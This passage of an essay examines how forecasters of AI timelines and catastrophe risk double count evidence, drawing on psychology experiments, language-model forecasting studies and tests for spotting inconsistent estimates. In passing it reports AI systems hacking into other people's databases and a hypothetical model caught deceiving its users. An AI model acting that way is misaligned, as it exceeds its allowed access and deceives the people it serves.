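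The developers of MYCIN had a similar problem when they collected numbers from experts. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), a paper from the 1980s that later went online, explains that certainty factors were supposed to measure how much a finding changed belief in a disease, but the experts instead estimated how likely the disease was given the finding. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine, had the same flaw. Its developers asked experts to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly to consider a diagnosis in a patient with a particular finding, and the program added up the ratings.

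Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of having a disease, and that the patient's cough is unrelated to it. If asked how strongly to believe in the disease given the cough, the doctor will still say 0.4. A program that treats that 0.4 as a certainty factor will apply a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and raise the probability to 53%, even though the cough is irrelevant. If our forecaster treated their new estimate of 21.25% as the strength of further evidence, the same mistake would raise it to 25.5%.

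A forecaster can reasonably use an overall judgement of how worrying the release is *instead of* the calculation from the date. They go wrong when they do the calculation and then add the overall judgement to it.

### Re-estimating conditional risk because AI is faster

A forecaster who changes their timelines may sensibly want to review the rest of the argument too, but "AI is moving faster than I thought" can seem like a reason to change almost every number in it.

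The error from double counting grows with the number of steps in the argument. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four probabilities, each 70% and each conditional on the steps before it, to get an estimate of 24%. After an impressive release, they raise each probability to 77%, which increases the estimate by almost half, to 35%. If the first step is that advanced AI arrives early, the other three probabilities should already assume it, and the forecaster needs a separate reason to change them.

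*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post, gives an example of updating linked estimates with less overlap. It works through eleven claims, any one of which would be a reason not to expect AI doom, and compares the results with a similar exercise from a year earlier. Rapid progress strengthened the author's belief that AGI would probably exist by 2040. Cases of AI systems doing things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other people's databases, made the author less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness. But the author became more optimistic that people would catch a rogue system in time, because the danger now seemed to be emerging gradually and recent incidents had got the attention of companies and governments.

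The author's risk estimate, before accounting for other people's opinions, rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. The author gave different reasons for changing different claims, and one of the changes lowered the estimate, though any of these judgements is open to dispute.

### Borrowing a figure that has already moved

Forecasters also borrow dates and risk estimates from other people, who have usually heard the same news. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder to mid 2028 partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He and his colleagues had also added the model to their data, and he now estimated that the length of the coding tasks AI can do was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, partly because new models were keeping up a fast trend.

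A reader who adopts the 2028 date and then moves it earlier because Opus 4.6 is impressive counts the model twice. It is harder to tell whether Kokotajlo did the same, because that depends on whether Kokotajlo was impressed by something that the measurements of task length had missed.

Forecasters borrow from one another too. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated how quickly AI's contribution to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it was growing more slowly. A reader who treats Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts as independent opinions therefore counts some of Lifland's caution twice, and may end up with timelines that are too long.

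Brendan Halstead checked for this kind of overlap in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Halstead thought weaknesses in models' reasoning and alignment might delay the automated coder. But those weaknesses had already limited how much AI was helping programmers, so the trend should reflect them. Halstead was still concerned that reasoning and alignment might improve more slowly than technical skill, and hold back progress more in future than they had so far.

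Borrowed risk estimates can have the same problem. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* combines its author's own estimate of 42.22% with one from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2050. The author gave this estimate a weight of 60%, down from 80% the year before. The old weight would have produced about 9.1%, so the change nearly doubled the result.

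One reason for the change was that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. They had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. But they had also raised their estimates of catastrophe since earlier surveys. If they did this because AI had surprised them, the 0.88% estimate already includes part of the correction, and trusting that estimate less because of the same surprise may correct for the surprise twice. This objection doesn't apply to the author's other reason, which is that being good at short-term questions with clear answers may not make someone good at judging a risk like this one.

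The previous year's estimate may have counted evidence twice in the other direction. The author had cut it from 37.5% to 3.38% with several adjustments, including one for failed predictions of the end of the world and another for the superforecasters' low estimates. The superforecasters had probably considered the failed predictions too, and if so, the same history lowered the estimate twice. The author now calls these adjustments "completely wrong", though for other reasons.

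### Forgetting the first update

People often remember a number for longer than the reasons for it. Someone might move their date forward in April because of a new model, then read a long article about the same model in June. The article is new to them, and by then they no longer remember that the model is already one of the reasons for their date.

The names people give their updates can add to the confusion. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked whether the post made too much of a single model. Its author replied that most of the update had not come from GPT-5, and that the release had just prompted Greenblatt to write up the year's changes of mind.

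Someone who had followed AI closely that year would already have counted much of this evidence. If they thought of the post as being about GPT-5, they might count the same evidence again.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance of early arrival, and three pieces of news in the spring each multiply the odds by 1.1. The chance rises to 36%. In August they read a summary of the spring's news, mistake it for new evidence, and raise the chance to 43%. With the conditional risks from the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe should have risen from 16% to 17.3%, but they now put it at 18.6%. They counted the same news twice within their timeline estimate, so they could make this mistake without judging the direct effect of a release.

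### Treating early arrival as certain

Treating early arrival as certain is a different mistake that can make this worse. In the earlier example, early arrival has a 56.25% chance after the release. A forecaster who ignores the chance of late arrival will put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, the risk conditional on early arrival, instead of the correct 21.25%.

They have used the release only once, so this isn't double counting. But it raises the estimate by 8.75 points too much, compared with 6.4 points for counting the release twice. If they make both mistakes, and multiply the odds by another 1.42 because the release was alarming, they get about 38%.

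Rounding can also lead forecasters to underestimate the risk. If the model had failed to appear, the correct estimate would have been 13.5%. A forecaster who ruled out early arrival would say 10%, and one who then counted the model's absence again would say 8.4%.

Psychologists have found that people round in this way. In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) give the example of a furry animal that has a 70% chance of being a rabbit and a 30% chance of being a skunk. If 80% of rabbits hop and 2% of skunks do, the chance that the animal hops is about 57%, but someone who decides it is a rabbit will say 80%.

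In one experiment, participants read about lakes that had lost two kinds of animal, sculpin fish and crayfish. Either one species of snail had caused both losses, or two other species had caused one each. Participants in the main analysis thought the single species was more likely, but on average they gave the two-species explanation a 34% chance. They then estimated the chance that bacteria would spread in the lake.

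Participants' average estimate was 71% if the single species "usually" led to bacteria and 60% if it "occasionally" did. Based on the size of that effect and the chances participants had given, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the less likely explanation should have raised the estimate by about five points, but it stayed at about 59%. Participants made their prediction as if that explanation were false, even though they had just said it might well be true.

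When Johnson and colleagues compared participants' answers in this experiment with what the participants' own probabilities implied, the data favoured neglect over correct weighting by a factor of only 1.43. But Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, found the same pattern across eight studies. They suggest that people round because it is hard to imagine what would happen in several possible worlds at once. MYCIN also rounded to save effort, but at the low end of the scale, treating certainty factors below 0.2 as zero in a chain of rules.

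Forecasters who publish a whole range of dates may be less prone to this than the participants who read about imaginary snails. In another of the 2015 experiments, participants could do the calculation when they were shown all four probabilities. For a forecaster, those would be the chances of early and late arrival and the risk of catastrophe in each case.

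## Do people and language models overcount shared evidence in experiments?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who forecast AI count a release twice. A direct test would need each forecaster's dates and conditional risks from before and after the release. Researchers aren't sure how to interpret even the changes in dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median date in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047. It leaves open whether the respondents were reacting to progress or continuing an old habit of expecting AGI in 15 to 25 years.

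The closest study to a direct test had a language model forecast questions that were not about AI risk. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 start with an estimate from a quantitative model, such as one that uses a share's usual price variation to estimate its chance of reaching a certain price. GPT-5.4 then looked for news that might change the estimate, gave each item a likelihood ratio, and multiplied the ratios to update the estimate. Before multiplying, it had to check that the first estimate didn't already include any of the items and that no two items had the same underlying cause.

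On 37 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 had an average Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better) of 0.0764 with both checks, 0.0817 without the first check, and 0.0824 without the second. We would expect this pattern if the checks prevented double counting, but 37 questions are few, and the checks may also have removed irrelevant news.

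The experiments on people use artificial tasks with known right answers. They can show that people are prone to this kind of mistake, but not how often AI forecasters make it.

### Four estimates that are partly the same

Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate, which was right on average but often some way off. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. Participants knew how this worked.

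In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. People in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original numbers because, for example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, that estimate must be 9. Anyone who simply averaged the four numbers they saw would answer 9.88, which gives computer A 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

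Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. The median answer in that round was 9.2, which scores 0.68. Over all ten rounds, the median score was also 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports, and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones, according to their online appendix.

The container in that round held 10 items, so the people who overcounted computer A happened to be closer to the truth. Overcounting pulls guesses too far towards the repeated estimate, whether that estimate is high or low, so it doesn't make guesses too high or too low on average. Similarly, a forecaster who counts a disappointing release twice becomes too calm.

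An AI forecaster's new date and general sense of danger are a little like two of the intermediaries, since both may combine the same release with other information. The forecaster's problem is harder in one way, because nobody has told them how much weight the release has in each. The task also differs, because the participants combined several reports about one number, while the forecaster reasons from a date to a risk.

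People did not improve over the rounds, and tripling the payment for accuracy only reduced the median to 0.65. Enke and Zimmermann also had people trade assets whose value depended on the hidden number, with feedback after every round. The median was 0.69, and market prices were wrong in the direction that overcounting predicts. In a more natural task, people estimated Germany's economic growth for 2012 from two newspaper articles, which reported overlapping forecasts from two research institutes. People again overcounted the shared part.

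When Enke and Zimmermann divided their participants statistically into two types, about 17% accounted for the overlap almost perfectly, and the other 83% had a typical score of 0.79.

### Why people missed the overlap

The published version of the study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), attributes the mistake to the complexity of the task combined with people's difficulty in noticing the problem. The evidence comes from variations on the task, each with about 47 participants:

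| What Enke and Zimmermann changed | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.68 |
| Tripled the payment | 0.65 |
| Used a simpler set of signals | 0.00 |
| Let people compare overlapping signals with independent ones | 0.02 |
| Added a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Told people to work out the average of the computers' own estimates | 0.00 |

The last two changes didn't alter the numbers or the arithmetic. People could do the sums once they saw the need for them, so arithmetic can't have been the main obstacle.

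Participants could correct a distortion that affected each number separately, but they tended to miss one that came from how the numbers were related. In another version without averaging, each intermediary multiplied one computer's estimate by 1.5, and participants undid this almost perfectly. In a version that combined both problems, machines added a known amount to the intermediaries' averages. Participants subtracted that amount but then mostly ignored the remaining overlap.

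This is fairly encouraging for forecasters, because it suggests that asking "what is my date based on?" might help a lot. But the participants had a diagram of the whole arrangement in front of them, while a forecaster has to remember it. Individual scores also varied widely. In the simplest version, the median was zero but the standard deviation was 0.79, so some people were badly wrong.

The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. The median was 0.39 in a version with a fourth intermediary, a different payment rule and a stated starting range for the hidden number.

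### Long chains of inference

A forecaster who reasons from a release to an early date, and from an early date to catastrophe, is making an inference in stages. Evidence normally gets weaker at each stage. Suppose a report raises the probability that a battalion is armoured from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that its division was equally likely to be armoured or not before the report, and that 80% of the battalions in an armoured division are armoured, compared with 20% in any other division. The probability that the division is armoured then rises from 50% to only 68%. If a further conclusion depended on the division in the same way, its probability would rise to only about 61%.

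Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, tested whether people account for the uncertainty in each step of an inference. They gave 18 enlisted men 24 problems about an army division of unknown type. The evidence was about the division itself, one of its battalions, or a company within a battalion. The further the evidence was from the division, the more extreme the men's answers were compared with the correct ones. Johnson and Halpin concluded that the men didn't appreciate how much several uncertain steps weaken a conclusion. The sample was small, and their short account doesn't report how large the errors were.

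This mistake would make a forecaster's first increase in the risk of catastrophe too large, even before any second increase. It isn't double counting, because the men could make it while using each piece of evidence once. In the earlier worked example, the release was three times as likely if advanced AI was coming early, but only 1.42 times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe. A forecaster who overlooked this difference and multiplied the odds of catastrophe by three would raise its probability from 16% to 36%, instead of to 21.25%.

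### Does the latest estimate replace the old evidence?

Someone who follows Bayes' rule doesn't need to revisit old evidence in simple problems like drawing cards, because their latest estimate already includes it. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested whether people treat their estimates this way.

A computer chose between a deck of mostly blue cards and a deck of mostly orange ones. Participants drew four cards from the chosen deck, one at a time, replacing each card, and after every draw they stated the probability that it was the mostly blue deck. They could still see the earlier cards on the screen, but not their earlier answers. They then did separate problems in which Sarnoff gave them a starting probability and they drew a single card.

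Suppose someone has seen two cards, puts the chance that they came from the blue deck at 70%, and then draws a blue card. Their next answer should be the same as in a separate problem that starts at 70% and shows them one blue card. Sarnoff recruited 60 people for each of four versions and found that the answers differed. When the latest card was of the colour that had come up most often by then, people's answers were higher than in the matching single-card problem. If 60% of the cards in the blue deck were blue, the gap was 3.8 percentage points after the third card and 6.9 points after the fourth. If 80% were blue, the gaps were 4.1 and 13.6 points. In the 80% version, answers were also 16.4 points higher after a fourth card that went against the others.

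Sarnoff suggests that people were looking at the whole row of cards each time. A forecaster who rereads the year's AI news whenever a new model comes out may do something similar. If they add the result to an estimate that already includes the old news, they will count the old news again.

The participants don't seem to have gone that far. After three blue cards and one orange from the weaker decks, the correct answer was 69%, and the average answer across the different orders was 68.7%. Part of the gap may therefore have come from people reacting too little in the single-card problems. Making a new estimate from all the evidence is fine as long as the person discards the old one.

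Between a quarter and a third of participants also overreacted when the latest card contradicted the earlier ones. They often said the orange deck was more likely, although most of the cards they had seen were blue. People like this might abandon short timelines after one disappointing release, whether or not they counted it twice.

### Hearsay

Recommendations of a café from two colleagues are weaker support than they seem if only one of them has been there. Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with groups of three in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*. Each group had to work out whether it was on Planet Blue, where two thirds of the fish are blue, or Planet Red, where two thirds are red. Over ten rounds, each player occasionally caught a fish that only they could see, and rated their confidence about which planet they were on. Some players could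 see others' ratings.

Fränken and colleagues compared each person's answers with several models, including a "naïve" one that treats everyone's ratings as independent and a "rational" one that allows for the possibility that player C is partly repeating player B.

In the first experiment, 146 people each played with two simulated partners, B and C. The naïve model best fitted 48% of them and the rational model 24%. Some participants knew that C could see B's ratings. Given this, the ratings they saw favoured Planet Red, but only 34% of this group chose it. In the second experiment, all three players were human. Among the 21 people who knew that one of their partners could see the other's ratings, the naïve model best fitted 62% and the rational model 10%. In a third experiment, participants had to guess who could see whose ratings. When C could see B's, each model best fitted 29% of participants.

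Naïve reasoning didn't always do worse. In that last case the rational model's answer leaned slightly towards the wrong planet, while the participants' answers leaned towards the right one on average. The model was built on the assumption that the other players reasoned perfectly, and they didn't. So someone correcting for the fact that two forecasters talk to each other needs a fair idea of how much each was influenced, or the correction may do harm.

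### Could underreaction cancel it out?

In many experiments, people reacted too little to evidence. If a forecaster adjusts their estimate half as much as they should when they first count a release, counting it again might bring them to the right answer.

How people react to evidence depends on how strong it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People reacted too little to signals that were right more than about 64% of the time, and tended to react too much to weaker ones. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong. Earlier researchers mostly missed this overreaction to weak signals because they used strong ones. In a survey of 21 papers with over 500 experimental treatments of this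 kind, none had used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to their results. On average, people behave as if the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio were 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is its true value. We can use this curve to estimate how far underreaction might offset a double count.

The release in the worked example was weak evidence for catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of 1.42. On this curve, the forecaster would treat it as 1.48. The correct update is from 16% to 21.25%, but the forecaster would reach 22.0% by counting the release once and 29.6% by counting it twice. Overweighting the release and counting it twice both push the estimate too high.

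For strong evidence, underweighting and double counting shift the estimate in opposite directions, but not equally. On this curve, a forecaster would treat a true likelihood ratio of 20 as about 7.6, so counting the evidence twice would multiply the odds by about 57 instead of 20. Two full counts would equal one correct count only for evidence with a ratio of nearly 38,000.

However, the second count might well be smaller than the first. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how *many* signals they have received. Someone who has treated a ratio of 20 as 7.6 would need to multiply by only another 2.6 to reach 20, so a smaller second count could correct the first by luck, though they would have no way of knowing that it had.

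Johnson and Halpin found a similar switch in another experiment, in which 21 people each judged 60 reports from sources of varying reliability. The participants' odds were generally too cautious, but generally too high for the least reliable sources.

Augenblick and colleagues studied more than five million transactions on a sports betting exchange and more than four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, a share index. In both markets, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was a long way off and too little when it was close. Most AI news is weak evidence about a disaster that might happen decades from now, so if forecasters behave like these markets, they probably already overreact to most releases.

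### Copied news in language models

Many people now ask language models to summarise the news or make forecasts, so it matters whether the models can recognise shared evidence, which may be common in their sources. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026, *Copies Are Not Confirmations*) found that 18.9% of the articles in a sample of 200,000 English news articles were near copies of an article from another outlet, and they consider this a minimum.

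They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by made-up news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies made them more likely to accept a claim without helping them tell true from false.

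A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 64% of the false claims with one report and 76% with three copies, a difference that could be chance. Metales and colleagues also tried adding a note that all three reports were reprints of a single wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether, which looks like an overcorrection, since three copies of a report are still worth one report. (When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time.)

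These models are well behind the best available in late 2026. Shao and colleagues tested newer models on problems where they could calculate each answer's exact error.

### When counting a source once makes things worse

Each of the 2,976 problems had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each gave three reports about it. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. In some problems the errors in a source's three reports were independent, in others they were partly correlated, and in the rest the reports were copies. Shao and colleagues told the models which case applied and gave them all the numbers they needed. They then asked each question again with an added instruction to use only the earliest report from each source.

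Without the instruction, two of the four main models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 combined attempts. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly, and their average squared error on independent reports rose from almost zero to 0.044. The instruction made no difference when the reports were copies, because both models were already ignoring the copies.

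Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did overcount. Without the instruction, it gave three copies of a report about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports. The table below shows how the instruction changed its average squared error. The second column is the correct probability of "yes" for someone who starts at 50% and gets three "yes" reports from one source.

| Correlation between a source's errors | Correct probability | Haiku's error without the instruction | Haiku's error with it |
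|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 86.5% | 0.0139 | 0.0434 |
| 0.3 | 74.1% | 0.0185 | 0.0251 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 0.0221 | 0.0126 |
| 1 (copies) | 65.0% | 0.0312 | 0.0010 |

Counting each source once gives 65% in every row, which is much too low when the reports are independent, and counting every report in full always gives 86.5%. Haiku's errors were smaller without the instruction than with it in the first two rows, and larger in the last two.

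The fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, had a different problem. Its answers stayed too close to the starting probability. When the reports were independent, the instruction reduced Luna's error by 0.014, although Luna gave the instructed answer in only 165 of 744 problems. In nearly all of those, the instructed answer was the same as the starting probability. So a rule can improve a forecaster's answers even when the forecaster rarely follows it. Opus and Sol did worse despite following the instruction perfectly.

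Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler instruction. They told the models that a copy adds nothing and that the value of other reports from the same source depends on how those reports came about, and asked them to avoid counting either too much or too little. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error with copies by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction. A strict instruction may be better for someone who is known to overcount and is dealing with copies.

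Forecasters rarely know how closely their sources are related. In a follow-up with 998 of the problems, Shao and colleagues described the relationship in words instead of numbers. Opus then came within 0.001 of the correct answer on 319 problems and Sol on 435. Both had come that close on all 998 when the relationship was given in numbers.

The rule "count each release once" is too crude for the same reason. A forecaster who followed it would discard any direct evidence in a release, such as the signs of deception that raised the estimate from 21.25% to 24.3% in the worked example.

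## How can a reader test a published estimate for double counting?

If a forecaster uses the same release in two places, a reader has to find out whether the second use added any evidence. Suppose the forecaster from the worked example writes a short post after the release. The post raises the chance that advanced AI comes early from 30% to 56.25%, and the overall risk of catastrophe from 16% to 27.7%. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if advanced AI comes early and 10% if it comes late. The correct overall risk is 21.25%, but the reader doesn't know that yet.

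Six tests can help. Most need only the post or a few answers from its author, but the last needs a long record of forecasts.

### The range test

If the release changed only the forecaster's timelines, the new overall risk must be the average of the conditional risks, weighted by the new chances of early and late arrival. That average must be between 10% and 30%. The published 27.7% is in that range, so the error shows up only when the reader calculates the average, which is 21.25%. A reader can also work backwards from the published figure. With these conditional risks, an overall risk of 27.7% would require an 88% chance of early arrival, but the post gives 56.25%.

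A mismatch can have causes other than double counting. The conditional risks might be for human extinction while the overall risk is for any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, or the estimate might leave out the chance that advanced AI never arrives.

The sum can also be correct when the estimate double counts. Suppose the forecaster had counted the release a second time in the conditional risks, by multiplying the odds of each by 1.42. The published conditional risks would have been 37.8% and 13.6% and the overall risk 27.2%, and these figures are consistent with one another. So the reader should also look up the conditional risks from before the release and check why they changed.

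### The hold-the-date test

A reader can ask whether the release would still have made the forecaster more worried if a reliable source had already told them when advanced AI would arrive. In the worked example it wouldn't have, so nothing supports the second rise.

A reader who can't question the author can cross out any reasons given for the second rise that depend on the date. This would remove "There is less time to prepare" but keep "Testers caught the model deceiving its users."

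If someone holds the arrival date of advanced AI fixed at 2040, an impressive model released today suggests slower progress between now and then, which might give people more warning. The release could therefore lower their estimate of catastrophe risk.

A forecaster who has just been frightened by an early date may find it hard to imagine having known it all along, as the test requires. It is better to imagine a particular year, and then try a few others, because the expected date can change within a long period without the forecaster noticing.

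### The source test

A reader can list the observations behind each number. For the post, the release would appear under both "chance of early arrival" and "overall risk". This overlap doesn't prove double counting, since one release can provide two kinds of evidence, but it shows where to apply the hold-the-date test.

The same check applies to borrowed forecasts. If the author took the 56.25% from a friend who had seen the release, the release won't be on the author's list unless the author asked what the friend's forecast was based on. The reader has to trace each borrowed forecast back until the list contains observations and not just other people's opinions.

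This may not take long, because there may be few original opinions. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that probably only a small fraction of the people who state timelines have worked them out themselves. If people treat each other's dates as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people, the community becomes overconfident. The post asks people to say whom they are deferring to and how, for example that they put their own numbers into someone's model after half an hour's thought. It suggests doing the same in discussions of catastrophe risk.

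The lists include only what people remember and choose to mention. An author may forget that a release led them to change their date, or may give reasons that had little to do with the change.

### The one-step test

The forecaster can also check the result without using timelines, by estimating how likely the release was if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and how likely it was if not. In the example, these probabilities are 42.5% and 30%, which give the same 21.25% risk as the calculation through timelines. If the two methods disagree, either the forecaster has made a mistake or the release contained direct evidence about risk that the timeline calculation left out.

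*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models. It introduces a score for how well changes in a model's stated beliefs match the changes that Bayes' rule requires.

People may find it hard to keep their current feelings from influencing the two probabilities. A forecaster who is already alarmed might say that the release was twice as likely in a world heading for disaster, instead of 1.42 times as likely. The one-step method would then give 27.6%, almost the same as the published figure, so the double-counted figure would seem correct. It is safer to write down the probabilities before the release, or at least before doing the calculation through timelines.

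### The opposite-result test

A reader can ask what the forecaster would have done if the model had not appeared. This test relies on *conservation of expected evidence*, the rule that possible rises and falls in an estimate must cancel out on average. The table applies the test to the example.

| | Chance | Counted once | Counted twice whatever happens | Counted twice only if the model appears |
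|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model appears | 32% | 21.25% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| It doesn't appear | 68% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| **Weighted average** | | **16%** | **16.6%** | **18.0%** |

A forecaster who double-counts both good and bad news ends up with an average of 16.6%. That is only 0.6 points too high, because the exaggerated rise and the exaggerated fall nearly cancel, and nobody's probabilities are precise enough for a reader to notice so small an error. The test works better on a forecaster who double-counts only one kind of news. Double-counting only bad news makes the average two points too high, while double-counting only good news lowers it to 14.5%, about 1.5 points too low.

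Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk*, discussed earlier, gives an example of a much bigger failure. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You put the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your overall estimate is 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is scary smart, and your estimate rises to 50%. But an event you thought 80% likely could raise an 18% estimate to at most 22.5%.

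This kind of inconsistency could cost you money. Before the release, you would have agreed to sell, for $30 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. You expected the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, but when the time comes you think it is worth $50. (Collecting on it might be difficult.)

You might have jumped to 50% because you counted GPT-6 twice, or your 20% might have been too low from the start, which is the explanation Carlsmith has in mind. If you would be at 50% after seeing such a model, your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The opposite-result test shows that the numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them to change.

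The test also works best before the event, since a forecaster who has already seen the release can only guess how they would have reacted to its absence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models in advance for the chance of one event, the chance of another, and the chance of the first with and without the second. They asked each question separately, then checked whether the answers were consistent. To allow for noise, they failed a set of answers only if it was at least about as inconsistent as giving the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election, so a gap of 0.6 points would pass easily.

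Models that did well on some of the checks, including one on conditional probabilities, tended to forecast more accurately. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them consistent, its forecasts did not become more accurate. Likewise, a forecaster who edits their numbers until they pass these checks may not make them more accurate.

### Looking for drift over many questions

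A small gap is easier to find if a forecaster has answered hundreds of questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' starting estimates predicted the direction in which those estimates changed as the models reasoned. A sound forecaster's starting estimates shouldn't predict this, so the score should be about zero. A positive score means that high estimates tend to go up and low ones tend to go down. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type had positive scores. On forecasting questions the average was 0.037, so an estimate that started ten points higher rose by about 0.37 points more at each step.

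Counting new evidence twice has the opposite effect. In the table, the average rises from 16% towards 50%. By the same arithmetic, a forecaster who starts at 84% falls to 83.4%. If half the questions started at 16% and half at 84%, the score would be about -0.017. The models He and colleagues tested, which are now old, seem to have had a different problem. They may have double counted old evidence by treating the reasons for their first answer as new evidence for it.

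He and colleagues point out that a single example can't show whether a change in confidence is justified or biased, because a model may have become more confident after it produced a better argument.

### The excess-movement test

Some people change their minds a great deal without getting closer to an answer, and *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a test for this. It defines *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in an estimate, and *uncertainty* as the probability that something will happen multiplied by the probability that it won't. For a sound forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

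With probabilities in percentage points, the forecaster's uncertainty before the release is 16 × 84 = 1,344. It rises to 1,673 if the model appears and falls to 1,170 if it doesn't, so on average it falls by about 13. The movement is 5.25² = 27.6 if the model appears and 2.47² = 6.1 if it doesn't, so on average it is also about 13.

If the forecaster counts the result twice, the average movement is 57.9 and the average fall in uncertainty is 17.5. The two should be equal, but the movement is about 3.3 times as large.

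For a single release, this is the same error as the 0.6-point gap in the opposite-result test, though it looks much worse. The excess movement is that gap multiplied by 68, the difference between 84 and 16. The ratio is large because one release tells us so little about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

A reader also can't calculate the ratio from one change. If the model appears, even the sound forecaster becomes more uncertain, because 21.25% is closer to 50% than 16% is. The two quantities are equal only on average, over all the results that were possible. A long series of forecasts gives the reader many changes to average. It also adds up errors in opposite directions that would otherwise cancel, since drifting up from 16% and drifting down from 84% both count as excess movement.

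One of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas implies that a sound forecaster who starts at 16% has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a total movement of more than about 20,000 on this scale. The jump from 16% to 27.7% adds 136 to that total. A single series would need nearly 150 jumps of that size before a reader had good reason, under this formula, to reject the forecaster's reasoning.

Combining many series is more practical. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who exaggerated evidence slightly, by raising each likelihood ratio to the power of 1.2. Counting everything twice would raise it to the power of 2. The test detected this exaggeration 10% of the time with ten series, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. It wrongly flagged comparable forecasters who weighed evidence correctly about 5% of the time.

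They then applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved theirs too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Brown and Chan (2025) found in *How Much Can I Make?* that Americans' expectations about their wages moved more than five times as much as they should have.

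These people may not have been double-counting, because someone who forgets part of what they knew, and so underweights their previous estimate, also moves too much. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, giving the previous odds 75% of their proper weight produced 2.44 times the right amount of movement, while giving new evidence 125% of its proper weight produced only 1.27 times the right amount.

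Random swings in mood can also add to an estimate's movement without reducing uncertainty. Carlsmith reports being very worried about AI on some days and finding the argument oddly specific on others, and passes on Katja Grace's suggestion that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once.

The test can't detect a mistake in a change that starts from exactly 50%, and it won't catch a forecaster who ignored a release. A reader also can't apply it to a list of expected arrival dates without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was about each one. If someone's expected date moves by two years, the movement is two squared, or four, and the variance of their timeline should fall by four on average. Augenblick and Rabin show that without the variance, any sequence of expected dates could have come from sound reasoning.

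### How much should an estimate move in total?

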